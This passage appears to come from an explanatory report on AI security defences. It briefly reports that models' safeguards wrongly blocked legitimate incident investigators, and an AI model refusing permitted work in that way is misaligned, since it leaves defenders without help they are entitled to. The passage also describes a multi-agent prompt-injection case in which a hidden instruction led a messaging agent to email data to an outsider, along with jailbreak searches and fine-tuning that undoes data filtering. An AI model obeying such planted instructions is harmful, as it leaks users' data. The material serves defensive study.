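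The hidden instruction changed neither the database agent's program nor the coordinator's. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore treated the hidden instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The data leaked even though each agent kept to a plan based on what it took to be its user's request.

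Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which cut the attack success rate in their tests from 0.2 per cent to zero. The change also stopped agents from completing some ordinary tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The fix patches a newly found weakness, but it is more general than retraining on examples because it blocks every injection that relies on this confusion.

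Vague requests are harder to protect. A planning model can't write the program in advance if the user says "do whatever this email asks", because the email determines the actions. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often on such tasks than on tasks where the user named the action. They also point out that people rarely spell out every detail when delegating work to an agent. A user who wants the full guarantee has to give more exact instructions or approve some actions individually.

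The interpreter can also have flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python, the language CaMeL's plans are written in, has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. It suggests a simpler language built for the purpose. Flaws in the interpreter would at least be ordinary software bugs rather than failures of a model's learned behaviour.

### How much protection do several layers add?

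If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If all three miss the same attacks, together they miss 10 per cent, the same as one safeguard alone.

Even a small overlap in the attacks that safeguards miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If 1 per cent of attacks defeat any safeguard of this kind, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest, the three together miss 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if they were fully independent. A fourth safeguard lowers the figure only to 1.01 per cent. An attacker who adapts will look for the attacks that defeat every safeguard.

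Layered defences have worked well against accidental failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with its separate biology classifiers disabled. An early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading the screening of biological orders. Versions with the full safeguards refused all of them throughout, so the classifiers had compensated for a fault in the model. The testers could see this fault only because they had tested the model without the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without them.

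A defence can improve on average without getting much better at stopping determined attackers, as Google DeepMind's experience shows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a cheap probe of the model's internal numbers to decide clear cases of cyber misuse, and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

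Attackers have also beaten layered defences. When Nasr and colleagues put a model trained to resist prompt injection behind a filter, their search needed twice as many queries as against the filter alone but succeeded about as often. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Those systems generally combine several safeguards, so a single attack can evidently get through more than one.

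Multiplying the miss rates of separately built layers gives a reasonable estimate of how often they will all miss an accidental fault, but it greatly overstates their protection against an attacker who can practise on the whole system. Layers that examine the same text are especially likely to share weaknesses, because one way of disguising an attack may fool them all.

### Checks on accounts and people

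Safeguards that use information other than the prompt are more likely to fail independently. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet people who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave. Rewording a prompt doesn't change who opened the account or how many of its requests a classifier blocked last week. Request limits also slow Best-of-N and other searches without recognising any particular attack. An attacker can still steal a vetted person's account or spread the work over many accounts, but doing so takes different skills from writing a jailbreak.

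Companies can also detect misuse after it has happened. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Some defences work outside the model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, starts from the assumption that people will find ways around any single safeguard. Her team's strategy combines limits on access to dangerous information with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that can trace an attack to its source. A successful jailbreak doesn't get an order past a DNA supplier's checks, so these layers are more plausibly independent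 of each other than two classifiers reading the same conversation.

Access checks can shut out defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators tried to use Claude models to analyse the attack. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models. Vetting can prevent such mistakes only for people who were accepted before the emergency.

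Limits on access may also become less effective as AI agents improve. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. An attacker who could do this would not need to pass the developer's vetting.

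### Models that never learn the dangerous material

A jailbreak gains an attacker very little if the model can't do the dangerous task. Developers can try to prevent a model from learning how by filtering its pretraining data, the large collection from which it first learns. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by a third, and it preserved their useful abilities. Much of the harmful knowledge remained, however. On a test where guessing scores 25 per cent, for example, a cut of that size would lower a score of 55 per cent to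 45.

Filtering training data is particularly attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove most other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training intended to restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining often fail within a few hundred steps.

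However, running many fine-tuning steps need not be expensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included AISI researchers, then tested filtering on protein language models, a more specialised kind of model that learns to predict missing parts of protein sequences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and others on sets that excluded various groups of viral proteins.

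The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and its effect grew with the size of the model. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the models were trained on all the data, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

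Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the pretraining tokens, and cost less than $80. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the filter as effective and selective but not necessarily durable. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reported that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

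The $80 figure leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, although most of the relevant protein data is public. The cost also rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But they tried only one recovery method, and cheaper ones may exist. They trained each model only once, used one type of network, and measured general performance on viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

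Filtering should last longer in a hosted model if the company doesn't let customers fine-tune it. But the model may still be able to use dangerous information that a customer puts in the prompt or an agent finds online.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | Usefulness | Cost | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Ordinary accuracy falls as the noise increases | Around 100 runs per picture, and far more for a certificate | Works with open or closed models |
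| Fixed plans for agents | Some tasks fail, especially vague ones | Extra models, an interpreter, and rules that someone has to write | Works with open or closed models |
| Layers and access checks | Harmless requests get blocked, and unvetted users lose some features | Computing, and staff to vet users and investigate alerts | Needs a company that controls the model and monitors its users |
| Pretraining filters | Legitimate researchers lose the same abilities as attackers | Training from scratch, with little chance to correct the filter later | Allows open release, but fine-tuning can undo the filter |

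Usefulness and security conflict least when the user is the potential victim. Someone whose agent reads untrusted web pages has good reason to accept a fixed plan and an occasional failed task, and no reason to remove the protection. Access checks and pretraining filters are meant to stop the user, so they keep working only if the user can't remove them.

Developers can make two versions of a model so that legitimate researchers lose less. One experimental method confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer deletes those parameters from the public version and gives the complete one only to trusted users. The developer still has to vet people, and attackers may try to steal the complete version.

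AISI notes that some developers have cited data filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights openly. If, as the protein results suggest, anyone with the right data can undo the filter for less than $80, a developer who wants the filter to last has to restrict access to either the model or the data. Either restriction gives up some of the openness that the filter was supposed to make safe.
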